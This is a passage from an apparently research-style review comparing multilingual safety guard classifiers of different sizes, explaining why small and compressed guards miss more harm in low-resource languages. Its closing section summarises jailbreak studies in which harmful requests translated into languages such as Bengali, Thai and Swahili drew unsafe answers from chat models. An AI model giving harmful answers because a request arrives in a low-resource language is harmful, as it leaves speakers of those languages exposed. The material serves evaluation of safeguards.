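Kumar and colleagues trained the 7B and 0.5B versions of PolyGuard on the same examples in 17 languages. The 0.5B version scored slightly higher than the 7B version in English on both RTP-LX and MultiJail, but about 12 points lower in the other languages. An operator comparing them only in English would have no reason to choose the larger one. MultiJail includes Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, none of which is among the 17 training languages.

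The size of the effect depends on the test. On Aegis, which Yang and colleagues had translated into eight languages, the gap grew from 4.9 to 11.8 points. On OpenAI Moderation it grew only from 4.9 to 6.3, because the small guard also lost five points in English. On XSafety the gap barely changed, from 36.7 to 37.1, because even the 7B guard scored only 35 outside English and had little room to fall.

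Kumar and colleagues also measured recall on several collections of harmful text. The 0.5B guard had higher recall than the 7B guard on two English collections, by about two and four points. Its recall was two points lower in Portuguese, six lower in Ukrainian and nine lower on a set of Thai tweets, where it caught 37% of harmful posts. The smaller guard did worse in Thai even though its safety training included Thai. The collections contained only harmful items, so they cannot show whether the small guard also raised fewer false alarms.

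A small guard doesn't always miss more than a larger one. The larger Ministral guard, with 8 billion parameters, had lower recall than the 0.5B guard in both Ukrainian and Thai. Its recall was also lower in English, so it may flag less of this kind of text in general.

Messages that mix languages seem to cause the same problem to a lesser degree. On a code-switched version of Aegis, the drop from English was 2.7 points for the 7B guard and 4.4 for the 0.5B guard. On a separate set of harmful code-switched requests, the drop was 5.6 points for the 7B guard and 10.3 for the 0.5B guard. The Aegis figures suggest that a small guard performs better on mixed messages than on fully translated ones, perhaps because it can still recognise some of the words.

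### Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard: the gap grows gradually

Qwen3Guard comes in 8B, 4B and 0.6B sizes. It labels messages safe, controversial or unsafe, and the scores in the table are for its strict mode, which counts controversial messages as unsafe. The gap widened by 3.6 points from 8B to 4B, and by another 6.2 from 4B to 0.6B, a reduction of nearly three halvings. These scores show no sign that performance outside English suddenly collapses at a particular size, at least on average over 30 languages.

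That group is not limited to low-resource languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives scores for individual languages, and the losses extend well beyond low-resource ones.

| Language | Share of safety training data | F1 at 8B | F1 at 0.6B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9% | 92.1 | 90.2 | 1.9 |
| French | 3.0% | 90.8 | 87.3 | 3.5 |
| Chinese | 26.6% | 90.6 | 85.2 | 5.4 |
| Indonesian | 5.4% | 75.3 | 68.2 | 7.1 |
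| Korean | 9.9% | 86.2 | 77.1 | 9.1 |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 88.4 | 75.7 | 12.7 |

Languages with more safety data didn't always lose less. Korean had more than three times as much as French but lost more than twice as many points. What the base model had already learned about each language may matter more than the number of safety examples.

An operator's settings can matter more than model size. In loose mode, which counts controversial messages as safe, the gap on RTP-LX is 30.9 points for the 8B model and 36.4 for the 0.6B model. Switching the 8B model from strict to loose mode widens the gap more than staying in strict mode and replacing it with the 0.6B model. RTP-LX counts many mild harms as harmful, so loose mode suits it badly, but the mismatch is much worse outside English.

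The two sizes of YuFeng-XGuard allow a clean comparison because both score 87.7 in English on RTP-LX messages. The gap grows from 7.9 points in the 8B version to 14.2 in the 0.6B version entirely because the smaller version scores lower in other languages. Lin and colleagues trained the 0.6B version by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output of a larger one, but this did not pass on all of the 8B version's ability in other languages.

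Lin and colleagues also retested Qwen3Guard on RTP-LX. In strict mode, they found a gap of 2.5 points at 8B, 6.0 at 4B and 11.8 at 0.6B, compared with 8.2, 11.8 and 18.0 in the Qwen team's own results. The English scores were about six points lower in the retest, while the scores for the less-covered languages hardly changed. The two teams may have selected or labelled the English items differently. They still found a similar effect of size, with the gap growing from 8B to 0.6B by 9.3 points in the retest and 9.8 in the Qwen team's results. The two sets of results are not fully independent, because Alibaba also develops the Qwen models.

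### Why the gap barely moves for answers

In the Qwen team's results, the strict-mode gap on PolyGuard-Response, the test of answers, grows only from 1.4 points at 8B to 2.9 at 0.6B. This may be because answers are easier than messages for a small guard, or because the test contains easier languages. We can check both explanations with the results of Lin and colleagues, which cover messages and answers from RTP-LX and from PolyGuard's test set. The table gives the gap between English and the less-covered languages.

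| Gap in F1 points | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX messages | 2.5 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| PolyGuard messages | 3.4 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| RTP-LX answers | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| PolyGuard answers | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Both explanations seem partly right. For messages, size matters less on the PolyGuard test, where the less-covered languages are Czech, Dutch, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Swedish and Thai, most of which have plenty of online text. But the effect of size also nearly disappears when the guards judge answers from RTP-LX instead of messages.

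Length is one possible reason. Kumar and colleagues note that RTP-LX messages are short, so a guard that doesn't recognize one important word may have no other clue that the message is harmful. Harmful answers are often more explicit than messages. But none of these researchers tested this explanation by shortening the answers. The Burmese results below also show that a small guard can fail badly on answers in a language it has barely learned.

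### What compression did to Llama Guard

The Llama Guard 3 results are from November 2024, too old to be a guide to current products. They are still useful because Fedorov and colleagues report false alarms as well as F1 and compare a 1B guard with a compressed version of about the same design.

The compressed version, the one that runs on a phone, has 12 layers instead of 16 and stores most of its parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16. Fedorov and colleagues also trained it to imitate an 8-billion-parameter guard model, which raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary training. These are the results for six of the nine languages they tested.

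| F1 (false positive rate, %) | 8B | 1B | 1B, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9 (4.0) | 89.9 (9.0) | 90.4 (8.4) |
| French | 94.3 (3.6) | 93.9 (1.2) | 87.3 (7.2) |
| Italian | 87.3 (3.8) | 89.7 (11.1) | 89.7 (11.1) |
| Indonesian | 91.5 (4.8) | 87.5 (8.3) | 83.3 (12.1) |
| Vietnamese | 89.0 (3.4) | 81.9 (9.9) | 82.5 (13.0) |
| Hindi | 87.1 (5.0) | 81.5 (8.8) | 78.2 (10.4) |

The gap between English and Hindi grew from 6.8 points at 8B parameters to 8.4 at 1B and 12.2 after compression. In Vietnamese, the share of harmless items that the guard wrongly flagged rose from 3.4% to 13.0%, while in English it only about doubled. Compression slightly improved both measures in English, so testing only in English would not have shown any damage.

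Hindi is not typical, though. The average gap for all eight other languages barely changed, at 5.1 points for 8B, 4.5 for 1B and 6.0 after compression. Italian scored higher at 1B than at 8B, but with nearly three times as many false alarms. Fedorov and colleagues state that the compressed guard matched or beat the ordinary 1B guard on F1 in five of the eight languages, but by their own scores it did so in only four (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese).

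Meta used its own unpublished test, and none of the nine languages is low-resource. The near-constant average may therefore mean only that a classifier with a billion parameters has enough capacity for these widely written languages.

### An outside test in Burmese, Tamil and Tagalog

Tasawong and colleagues tested both sizes of Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard in languages with much less online text. The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores on users' messages about general safety topics. Tasawong and colleagues list the larger PolyGuard as an 8B model, but it is the 7B guard described above.

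| F1 | English | Vietnamese | Thai | Tagalog | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.1 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 80.4 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 59.6 | 40.2 | 17.4 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 72.2 | 72.1 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 84.3 | 80.9 | 76.9 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 21.1 |

The small guards trail the large ones by one to four points in English and by more than 50 in Burmese. The gap between English and Burmese grows from 15 points in the large Llama Guard model to 63 in the small one, and from 14 to 63 in PolyGuard. The increase is almost the same in both families, although they have different base models and training data.

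A guard's F1 score and false positive rate can be used to estimate its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches. F1 equals 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall + false positive rate × the number of harmless messages per harmful one). Llama Guard 3 1B had an F1 of 17.4 in Burmese and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless messages. If the test has about as many harmless messages as harmful ones, the guard caught roughly 10% of the harmful ones. Because it raised so few false alarms, a different ratio of harmless to harmful messages would hardly change this estimate. The same calculation gives the 8B version a recall of nearly 60%.

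PolyGuard 0.5B wrongly flagged 13.1% of harmless Burmese messages and, by the same calculation, caught about 13% of harmful ones. It was therefore flagging messages almost at random and would leave Burmese speakers nearly unprotected. The 7B version caught most of the harmful messages but also flagged 51% of the harmless ones, so it would block Burmese speakers too often.

A lower threshold would help only partly. The area under the precision–recall curve, which does not depend on the threshold, fell from 85.7 to 71.9 in Burmese between the 8B and 1B versions of Llama Guard, and from 93.9 to 90.1 in English. For PolyGuard, it fell from 78.4 to 56.7 in Burmese. Random guessing would score about 50 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages.

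The small guards also failed on Burmese answers, where the gap grew from 23 to 50 points for Llama Guard and from 12 to 52 for PolyGuard. In Tamil, the 1B Llama Guard wrongly flagged 20.9% of harmless answers, compared with 7.7% for the 8B version, and its F1 was 18 points lower. A small guard can therefore miss more harmful answers and wrongly flag more harmless ones in the same language.

PolyGuard's training data left out Vietnamese, Tagalog, Tamil and Burmese, yet the small version lost only three points in Vietnamese. A lack of safety examples therefore cannot fully explain its failure in the other three languages.

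Tasawong and colleagues also tested the classifiers on messages about Southeast Asian cultures. On the easier set, the gap in area between English and the region's other languages grew from 3.7 points with the larger PolyGuard to 14.9 with the smaller one, and from 1.8 to 5.4 with Llama Guard. On a harder set, Llama Guard's gap barely changed, and PolyGuard's shrank from 12.8 to 8.4 because the smaller version did so much worse in English.

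ShieldGemma shows a similar effect. The 2B version's F1 is about 24 points lower than the 9B version's in both English and Burmese. The gap between the two languages therefore stays at about 36 points, but the 2B version's F1 in Burmese is only 8.2.

Tasawong and colleagues conclude that guards with about half a billion parameters are too unreliable for safety use. The smallest guard they trained has 4 billion parameters, and its gap between English and Burmese was 8.3 points, compared with 6.1 for their 8B version. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards that monitor the actions of AI agents. The guards that tended to under-block all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, while open models with 17 to 30 billion tended to over-block.

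### CREST: a very small guard with a small gap

CREST is the main evidence that a guard can be very small without failing in low-resource languages. Bansal and Mishra tested its 279-million and 560-million-parameter versions in Galician, Icelandic, Afrikaans, Slovenian, Sinhala, Thai, Marathi, Pashto, Javanese, Hausa and Georgian, none of which they used in safety training. The smaller version averaged 81.5 in these languages, only about two points below its English score. This version has roughly half as many parameters as the PolyGuard version whose performance collapsed in Burmese.

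Doubling the model's size raised the average score in every one of the eleven languages. Bansal and Mishra take this as evidence that the larger model overcomes capacity dilution. But English improved almost as much, so the gap narrowed by only 0.6 points. More than half of that narrowing came from Thai, which rose from 77.7 to 84.7. The gap grew slightly for Afrikaans, Sinhala and Marathi because English gained more than they did.

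The larger version had mixed results on other tests. It scored the same as the smaller one on MultiJail and two points lower on Aya Red-teaming, another multilingual set of harmful requests. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test of cultural norms, it scored 56.8, compared with 69.4 for the smaller version. That test may measure cultural knowledge more than language, but the result still shows that the larger version is not always safer. On IndicSafe, whose safety labels are based on local norms in India, the larger version was ahead by just over one point.

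CREST's small gaps warrant caution. Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for both the training data and the eleven-language tests, so the guard may recognise text translated from English better than text originally written in these languages. The smaller version scored two points higher in Javanese than in English, largely because of an 11-point lead on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Over-flagging in Javanese could produce such a lead, but the paper gives no false positive rates by language to check this.

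### When a small guard beats a much larger one

Between model families, multilingual training can matter more than size. On the 30 less-covered languages of RTP-LX, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard scored 72.2 in strict mode, 14 points above ShieldGemma 27B and about twice the scores of WildGuard 7B and NemoGuard 8B. WildGuard and NemoGuard are more than ten times the size of Qwen3Guard and beat it in English.

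This does not contradict the results within model families. The small Qwen3Guard still trails its own 8B version by nearly 12 points in these languages, and also trails PolyGuard 7B, which had multilingual training too. A small multilingual guard is a better choice than a large English-centred one, but a large multilingual guard is usually better than either. However, Abdullahi and colleagues found that the 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard beat the 120B version in African languages.

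The advantage of multilingual training also depends on which languages it covers. In the Southeast Asian test, ShieldGemma 9B scored a poor 32.6 in Burmese, but the small PolyGuard scored only 21.1, despite its training in 17 languages.

### What these comparisons cannot separate

A small classifier is built on a small base model, which probably handles each language less well even before safety training. The comparisons therefore don't separate two possible causes of a wider gap: weaker language ability, and less capacity to learn about harm in many languages at once. A developer trying to close the gap would need to know the cause, because more safety examples might help with the second but do little about the first.

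The small and large versions within a family also differ in more than size. Meta based the 1B and 8B Llama Guards on different releases of its Llama models, and used a larger guard to help train the compressed one. Lin and colleagues used distillation only for their small guard, and trained only the large one to follow rules that an operator adds later. PolyGuard comes closest to a controlled experiment, because both sizes used the same training examples and base models from the same series.

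Kumar and colleagues ran each evaluation only once to save computing power, and none of the comparisons above has error bars. Differences of a point or two, such as the growth in the gap on PolyGuard's answers or the narrowing in CREST, could be due to chance. The differences in the Burmese results are much too large for that. The false positive rates in that test differ by multiples of 0.4 points, which implies about 250 harmless messages per language. Chance could shift a rate by several points in a sample that size, but not by 40 or 50.

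Most of these researchers tested their own guards. They want people to use them and have little reason to exaggerate a small guard's weakness in other languages, so the gaps they report are more believable. Tasawong and colleagues, whose guards compete with the ones they tested, have more to gain from showing that the small ones fail. They are also the only team here to report separate scores for low-resource languages at both sizes of a generative guard, so the evidence for the largest losses comes from one team's results in a few Southeast Asian languages.

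## Why would less capacity hurt some languages more than others?

The most likely reason is that the languages in a model compete unequally for the same parameters. English usually has the most training text and the largest share of the model's vocabulary, so it loses little when the model shrinks. A language with little text relies more on what the model has learned from other languages, and small models are worse at transferring that knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from general language models, and researchers disagree about how much of the loss in performance comes from having too few parameters and how much from the training data.

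### How languages share a fixed number of parameters

A guard's base model first learns from a huge collection of text in many languages, a stage called pretraining. Every sentence adjusts the same set of parameters, whatever its language.

Training one model on several languages helps at first. Spanish and Portuguese have similar words and grammar, so an adjustment that improves the model's Spanish often improves its Portuguese too. This effect, called cross-lingual transfer, is greatest for languages with little text, because the model has too few sentences in those languages to learn the same patterns from them alone.

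Each added language also brings conflicts. For example, "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. A model with enough parameters can learn to use the surrounding words to tell the two meanings apart. In a smaller model, an adjustment that improves the German reading may damage the English one, which researchers call interference. Once interference outweighs transfer, adding languages makes the model worse at the ones it already had, an effect called capacity dilution.

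Some pairs of languages interfere more than others. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, scored how much training on one language helps or harms another, for every pairing of 38 languages. They measured some pairs directly and estimated the rest. Scores below zero mean harm. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. Scores improved with model size, most of all for pairs that interfered with each other, such as English and Chinese. Shrinking a model should therefore increase interference most between languages that have little in common.

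That fits the small guards' sharp drop in performance in Burmese and Tamil, which have their own scripts. It fits Tagalog less well, because Tagalog uses the Latin alphabet and the small guards still did much worse than the large ones.

### What happened between 7 and 100 languages

The best-known experiments on capacity dilution are in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the Facebook paper in which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues introduced XLM-R, the encoder behind CREST. They pretrained models of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages, with English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu in every set. They then tested the models on XNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

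Increasing the number of languages in the model from 7 to 15 raised accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. Adding more languages after that lowered accuracy in every language. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

Conneau and colleagues then tried to reverse the loss by making the model wider. They increased its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, from 768 to 960 for 30 languages and to 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the original 7-language one, but the wider 100-language model still lagged behind it. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 tokens for every model, so 100 languages had to share as many tokens as 7.

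Two further experiments support that explanation. The first enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters the same. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points. The second enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to 512,000 tokens without changing the rest of the network, and accuracy rose by more than 3 points.

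The finished XLM-R also covers 100 languages, but it scored 15.7 points higher in Swahili than an earlier 100-language model. It had far more Swahili text, a larger vocabulary and longer training. Adding languages did lower scores in these experiments, but better training could raise them by several times as much.

### How much larger must a model be to add languages?

*ATLAS* puts numbers on the trade-off. Its 774 training runs include a set of models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of up to 50 languages. Each language in a mixture supplied the same amount of text. Longpre and colleagues measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts unseen text, and fitted this formula:

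L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss in one language, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens in that language, and K is the number of languages. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from the runs.

The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last term is the loss from having too little text. The exponents φ and ψ determine how each changes as languages are added. The fitted value of φ is 0.11, so doubling the number of languages multiplies the middle term by 2^0.11, an increase of about 8%. The fitted value of ψ is −0.04, so the last term shrinks slightly, which means that each language needs a little less text of its own when the model also learns from the others.

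When the number of languages grows by a factor r, a developer can keep the loss unchanged by holding each of its terms constant. The model must then grow by a factor of r^(φ/α), and the text in each language changes by a factor of r^(ψ/β). According to Longpre and colleagues, four times as many languages need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Since four is two doublings, one doubling multiplies model size by √1.4, or about 1.18, and total text by √2.74, or about 1.66. *ATLAS*, a summary by Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) on Google's research site, gives the same figures for one doubling.

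| Number of languages | Model size | Total training text | Text per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | × 0.83 |
| 4 times as many | × 1.40 | × 2.74 | × 0.69 |
| 8 times as many | × 1.66 | × 4.54 | × 0.57 |

By this formula, a model for 50 languages needs to be only about 2.6 times the size of a model for one language. The larger PolyGuard is 14 times the size of the smaller one. The multipliers above imply that α is about 0.45, so shrinking a model by a factor of 14 would more than triple the middle term.

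### Is a lack of parameters really the cause?

Three later works complicate this account. In the first, *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the damage to the training data. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 25 to 400 languages, using 100 billion tokens for each model, 40% of them English.

Foroutan and colleagues filled the other 60% in two ways. In the natural mix, each language appeared in proportion to the amount of text available in it. The English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and the loss in the other languages also stayed stable. In the smoothed mix, small languages appeared more often than their share of the text. The English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss in other languages rose by up to about 0.1. Part of that rise came from giving the larger languages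 less text, but some of it remained when the researchers held the amount of text in those languages constant. They conclude that repeating small languages fills the training with low-quality text, and they also name the finite capacity of models as a cause.

By contrast, *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (Rahbar, 2026) found that a tiny model did worse on average as it learned more languages. The model had 1.49 million parameters and was trained from scratch to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones, using one to twelve datasets, each in a different language or mixture of languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than leaving the text alone, its average score fell from 0.316 with two languages to 0.191 with twelve, a drop of about 40%. That average excludes Spanish and Italian, where the model scored below 0 at every stage but improved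 as languages were added.

Rahbar then capped the total amount of training data, and the drop grew to 52%. He concludes that data volume did not cause the decline. The cap does rule out growth in total data as the cause. But with twelve languages, each gets only about a twelfth of the capped total, so a shortage of data per language would also produce a steeper drop.

The version without a cap is better evidence because each language kept all its text. But training still stopped after at most 8,000 steps, which allows up to 58 passes through the English data alone but only seven through all twelve datasets together. Rahbar acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of fewer parameters per language from the effects of less training per language or interference.

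The third work, *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026), is a mathematical proof about how long a model's lists of numbers must be to represent many languages well. Here, representing them well means that meanings have the same nearest neighbours in every language, a sentence lies closer to its translation than to any sentence with a different meaning, and no two points come too close together.

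There is a proof that the list of numbers representing a text only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages. One part of the list represents the meaning, and a short second part identifies the language. The number of clearly different second parts grows exponentially with their length, so 30 extra numbers are enough for 7,000 languages. The smaller XLM-R already uses 768 numbers per token.

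The proof shows that a good arrangement exists, but not that a small model can learn it from limited text, or how many parameters the model needs to turn a Burmese sentence into the right list. It also assumes that all languages express the same set of concepts. Bafna and colleagues trained small encoders on 10 to 100 languages under eight sets of conditions, and quality fell in four. In the other four, the languages under test generally kept plenty of text.

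These results conflict less than their titles suggest. A good arrangement can exist in principle even if a model with 1.49 million parameters fails to learn it and one 2,000 times larger gets close. The results do disagree on whether adding languages does harm when the existing ones keep all their text. *ATLAS* finds mild harm, and Foroutan and colleagues find almost none in the natural mix. But *ATLAS* gave every language equal space, while most of the 400 languages in the natural mix probably contributed too little text to take up much space.

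*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* goes further than either, proposing that the loss in a language family depends only on that family's own share of the training data, whatever the other languages are. When Longpre and colleagues tested this law on their own runs, it explained 67% of the variation in loss, while their own law explained 98%. It failed badly at predicting the results of the largest models.

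The reassuring result from Foroutan and colleagues has limited bearing on small guards, because their 400-language model had 3 billion parameters, at least twice as many as any guard that counts as small here.

### Why English escapes most of the cost

Competition for parameters doesn't by itself explain why low-resource languages suffer most. In the *ATLAS* formula, the term for too few parameters does not depend on how much text a language has, so shrinking the model should raise the loss by about as much in English as in Swahili. In Rahbar's experiment, English had one of the largest drops in score, from 0.384 when the model learned only English to 0.088 when it learned from all twelve datasets.

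English did badly there because it made up only about 12% of the pooled data. In the experiments of Foroutan and colleagues, it made up 40%, and its performance barely dropped. How much of each language developers include in training strongly affects which speakers are worse off with a small model.

Conneau and colleagues controlled how much of each language the model saw with a number called α, which is unrelated to the α in the *ATLAS* formula. They raised each language's share of the text to the power α and sampled in proportion to the result. In the collection that *ATLAS* used, English has about 3,600 times as much text as Swahili. The model would see English and Swahili in that same ratio with α at 1, but it would see only about 12 times as much English with α at 0.3, the value they chose for XLM-R. Higher values improved the model's performance in English and French and worsened it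 in Swahili and Urdu.

Lowering α has a drawback because it means repeating the same small stock of Swahili text, and *ATLAS* found diminishing returns from such repetition in Hindi and Swahili. The smoothed mix that caused the damage in the 2025 experiments used almost exactly the same setting as XLM-R.

How well the large model understands each language to begin with may also matter. If it understands English much better than the task requires, it can get somewhat worse and still recognise a request for a bomb recipe, but if it barely understands Burmese, the same decline could leave it unable to tell what the message is about. An equal rise in loss would then produce a very unequal fall in recall, though none of these experiments tested this idea.

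### Why words in some languages break into more pieces

Before a model reads text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and Anikina, 2024) describes how one common type of tokenizer builds that vocabulary. It starts with single bytes, finds the pair that occurs together most often in the training text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats. Common words end up as one token, and rare words remain in pieces.

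"Common" here means common in the whole collection, so languages with a lot of text get most of the merges. The English word "poison" may be a single token that appears millions of times in the training data, while the Burmese word for it may be split into fragments that each also occur in many harmless words. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) cites earlier work that traces part of the gap between Bengali and English to this kind of fragmentation.

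Fragmentation probably hurts a small model more. The model has to combine the pieces of a word in its layers before it can classify the message, and a small model usually has fewer layers. The vocabulary also takes up parameters, because the model stores a list of numbers for every token. The smaller XLM-R stores 768 numbers for each of 250,000 tokens, which takes 192 million of its 270 million parameters and leaves about 78 million for everything else. The larger version has 550 million parameters, of which about 294 million are outside the vocabulary, nearly four times as many as in the smaller one.

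A developer of a small model must therefore choose between a short vocabulary that fragments words in many languages and a long one that leaves fewer parameters for the rest of the network. The XNLI experiments suggest that the long vocabulary is better, at least for an encoder with 100 languages. This may partly explain why CREST, which inherits XLM-R's vocabulary, had such small gaps for its size. But it is still an inference that fragmentation hurts small models more, because none of these works compared its effect in a small and a large version of the same model.

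Foroutan and colleagues faced the same choice. A vocabulary that served all 1,834 languages in their data source would have taken too much memory, so they used an existing tokenizer with 131,000 tokens. They warn that this may have limited performance in the lower-resource languages.

### What compression does to different languages

Developers can also shrink a model after training it. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning removes the parameters that seem to matter least. The compressed Llama Guard, which got worse in Hindi but slightly better in English, was both quantized and pruned. Studies of other models have found similar unevenness, though not in every case.

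In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) compressed four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters. Storing parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 did little harm. With a simple 4-bit method, the largest model's scores fell by 0.7% in languages with Latin script and by 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores fell by 3.0% and 3.7%. The smaller model lost more in both groups, but the difference between the groups was no wider.

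Across nine languages, the amount of text online in each language also explained 24% of the variation in losses at 8 bits and 63% with the simple 4-bit method. Another 4-bit method, which adjusts the rounding for small groups of parameters, removed more than half of the damage in languages written in non-Latin scripts.

Human judges who compared the 103-billion-parameter model's answers before and after careful 4-bit compression found much more damage than the automatic tests had detected. In Japanese, the automatic scores fell by 1.7%, while the judges' preference score fell by 16%. The human ratings confirm that compression does harm, but they don't confirm that it harms non-Latin languages more, because the preference score fell by 16.6% in French and by 4.6% in both Korean and Spanish. Marchisio and colleagues tested only languages that the models officially supported, and they expect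 greater losses in languages with little or no training text.

Some quantization methods use sample text, usually in English, to work out which parameters most need precise storage. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025), a newer study, reports that in tests on Llama 3.3 70B, English samples did not cause disproportionate losses in other languages, and samples in other languages brought no significant improvement. The result may not apply to small guards, which have far less spare capacity than a 70-billion-parameter model.

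The pruning evidence comes from a model about the size of a small safety classifier. In *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022) pruned mBERT, a 177-million-parameter encoder, while training it to find the names of people, places and organisations in 40 languages. They pruned the vocabulary in one version and kept it intact in another.

When Ogueji and colleagues removed 50% to 70% of the model's parameters outside the vocabulary, it improved slightly on 26 of the 40 languages, including Yoruba, Burmese and Javanese, which had only 100 training sentences each. A likely reason is that the full model had memorised its few examples, and pruning forced it to rely on more general patterns. When they pruned more heavily, up to 98%, performance fell, and it fell most for the languages with the least training data. Moderate compression may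 therefore be harmless or even useful for a low-resource language, but a developer can find the limit only by testing in that language.

Sentiment classification is the task closest to a safety classifier's, since it also puts a whole message into one of a few classes. Lia and Roy Dipta gave four sentiment classifiers 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations. mDistilBERT, a compressed model, labeled one version positive and the other negative in 28.7% of pairs, compared with 3.6% for the larger XLM-T. But compression alone does not explain mDistilBERT's result, because the models also differ in their training. The rate was only 8.6% for a second compressed model, trained partly on synthetic examples, and 20.0% for IndicBERT, which is specialized for Indian languages.

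### From language models to guards

These experiments tested text prediction, logical inference, spelling, names and sentiment, mostly in models without safety training. None measured how well a model detects harm. Applying the results to guards assumes that a guard inherits its knowledge of each language from its base model.

A safety classifier could plausibly inherit its base model's weakness in a language, because safety training uses so little text by comparison. XLM-R learned its 100 languages from more than two terabytes of text. CREST's 30,000 safety examples and their translations can teach a model which requests are harmful, but they are far too few to teach it Burmese. Inheritance would also explain why the small PolyGuard handled Vietnamese but not Burmese. Its safety data included neither language, but Vietnamese has much more text online.

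The size of the effect is harder to predict. Marchisio and colleagues found that compression hurts performance most on difficult tasks. One 35-billion-parameter model's score fell by 13.1% on mathematics in languages other than English, but by only 2.8% on average across tasks. Some harmful messages are easy to recognise from a single word, while others depend on slang, hints or irony. A small classifier might therefore keep its recall for blatant requests in Swahili but lose it for veiled ones, and an average score would hide the difference.

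To test whether guards inherit this gap from their base models, developers could measure how well the small and large base models understand ordinary text in each language, then check whether the guards lose the most recall in the languages where understanding drops most from the large model to the small one. They could also train both sizes on safety examples in one language at a time to see how much of the remaining gap comes from languages competing during safety training. If the gap stayed the same, the cause would lie in the base model.

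## What do non-English jailbreak studies add?

A jailbreak is a message or series of messages that gets a chat model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Few jailbreak studies in other languages tested a guard, but they show how well a chat model would refuse harmful requests by itself if the guard in front of it missed them. In 2023, leading chat models refused less reliably in low-resource languages. Many newer commercial models have only small gaps between languages, and some refuse more often outside English, but some open models still answer up to half of harmful requests in low-resource languages.

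When a guard screens requests to a chat model, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer is the guard's miss rate multiplied by the share of missed requests that the chat model answers unsafely. A weak guard therefore does little damage if the chat model refuses almost all of them, but speakers depend more on the guard in languages where the model refuses less reliably.

### The 2023 results

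Two studies from October 2023 drew attention to the problem. In one of them, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests and found that GPT-4 gave many more harmful answers in low-resource languages. Marx and Dunaiski (2026) report in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* that the rates of harmful answers were comparable to those of much more complex attacks.

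The second study, by Deng and colleagues, is closer to the question of protection because it separates people who try to defeat a chat model's refusals from people who write in their own language and get an unsafe answer. To study the second group, they sent ChatGPT and GPT-4 the 315 plain requests of MultiJail, which native speakers had translated into nine languages. In one example, ChatGPT refused a question about self-harm in English and Chinese but gave unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

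| Unsafe answers to plain requests (%) | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |

Deng and colleagues describe the risk in low-resource languages as about three times that in high-resource languages other than English. Compared with English, the rate of unsafe answers was about 24 times as high for ChatGPT and 11 times as high for GPT-4. Those ratios are imprecise because ChatGPT gave only two unsafe answers in English and GPT-4 gave only three. ChatGPT's rate also varied widely among the low-resource languages. It was 28% in Bengali but only 8% in Swahili, which was lower than its rate in Thai, a medium-resource language.

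These rates don't show how often ordinary users received unsafe answers. Most of the requests came from a collection of deliberate attempts to get harmful answers out of a model, and few everyday messages resemble them.

A low rate of unsafe answers can also mean that a model did not understand the requests. Vicuna, an open model without specific safety training, gave unsafe answers to 57% of the English requests and 29% of those in low-resource languages, but 62% of its answers in the low-resource languages were irrelevant or incoherent.

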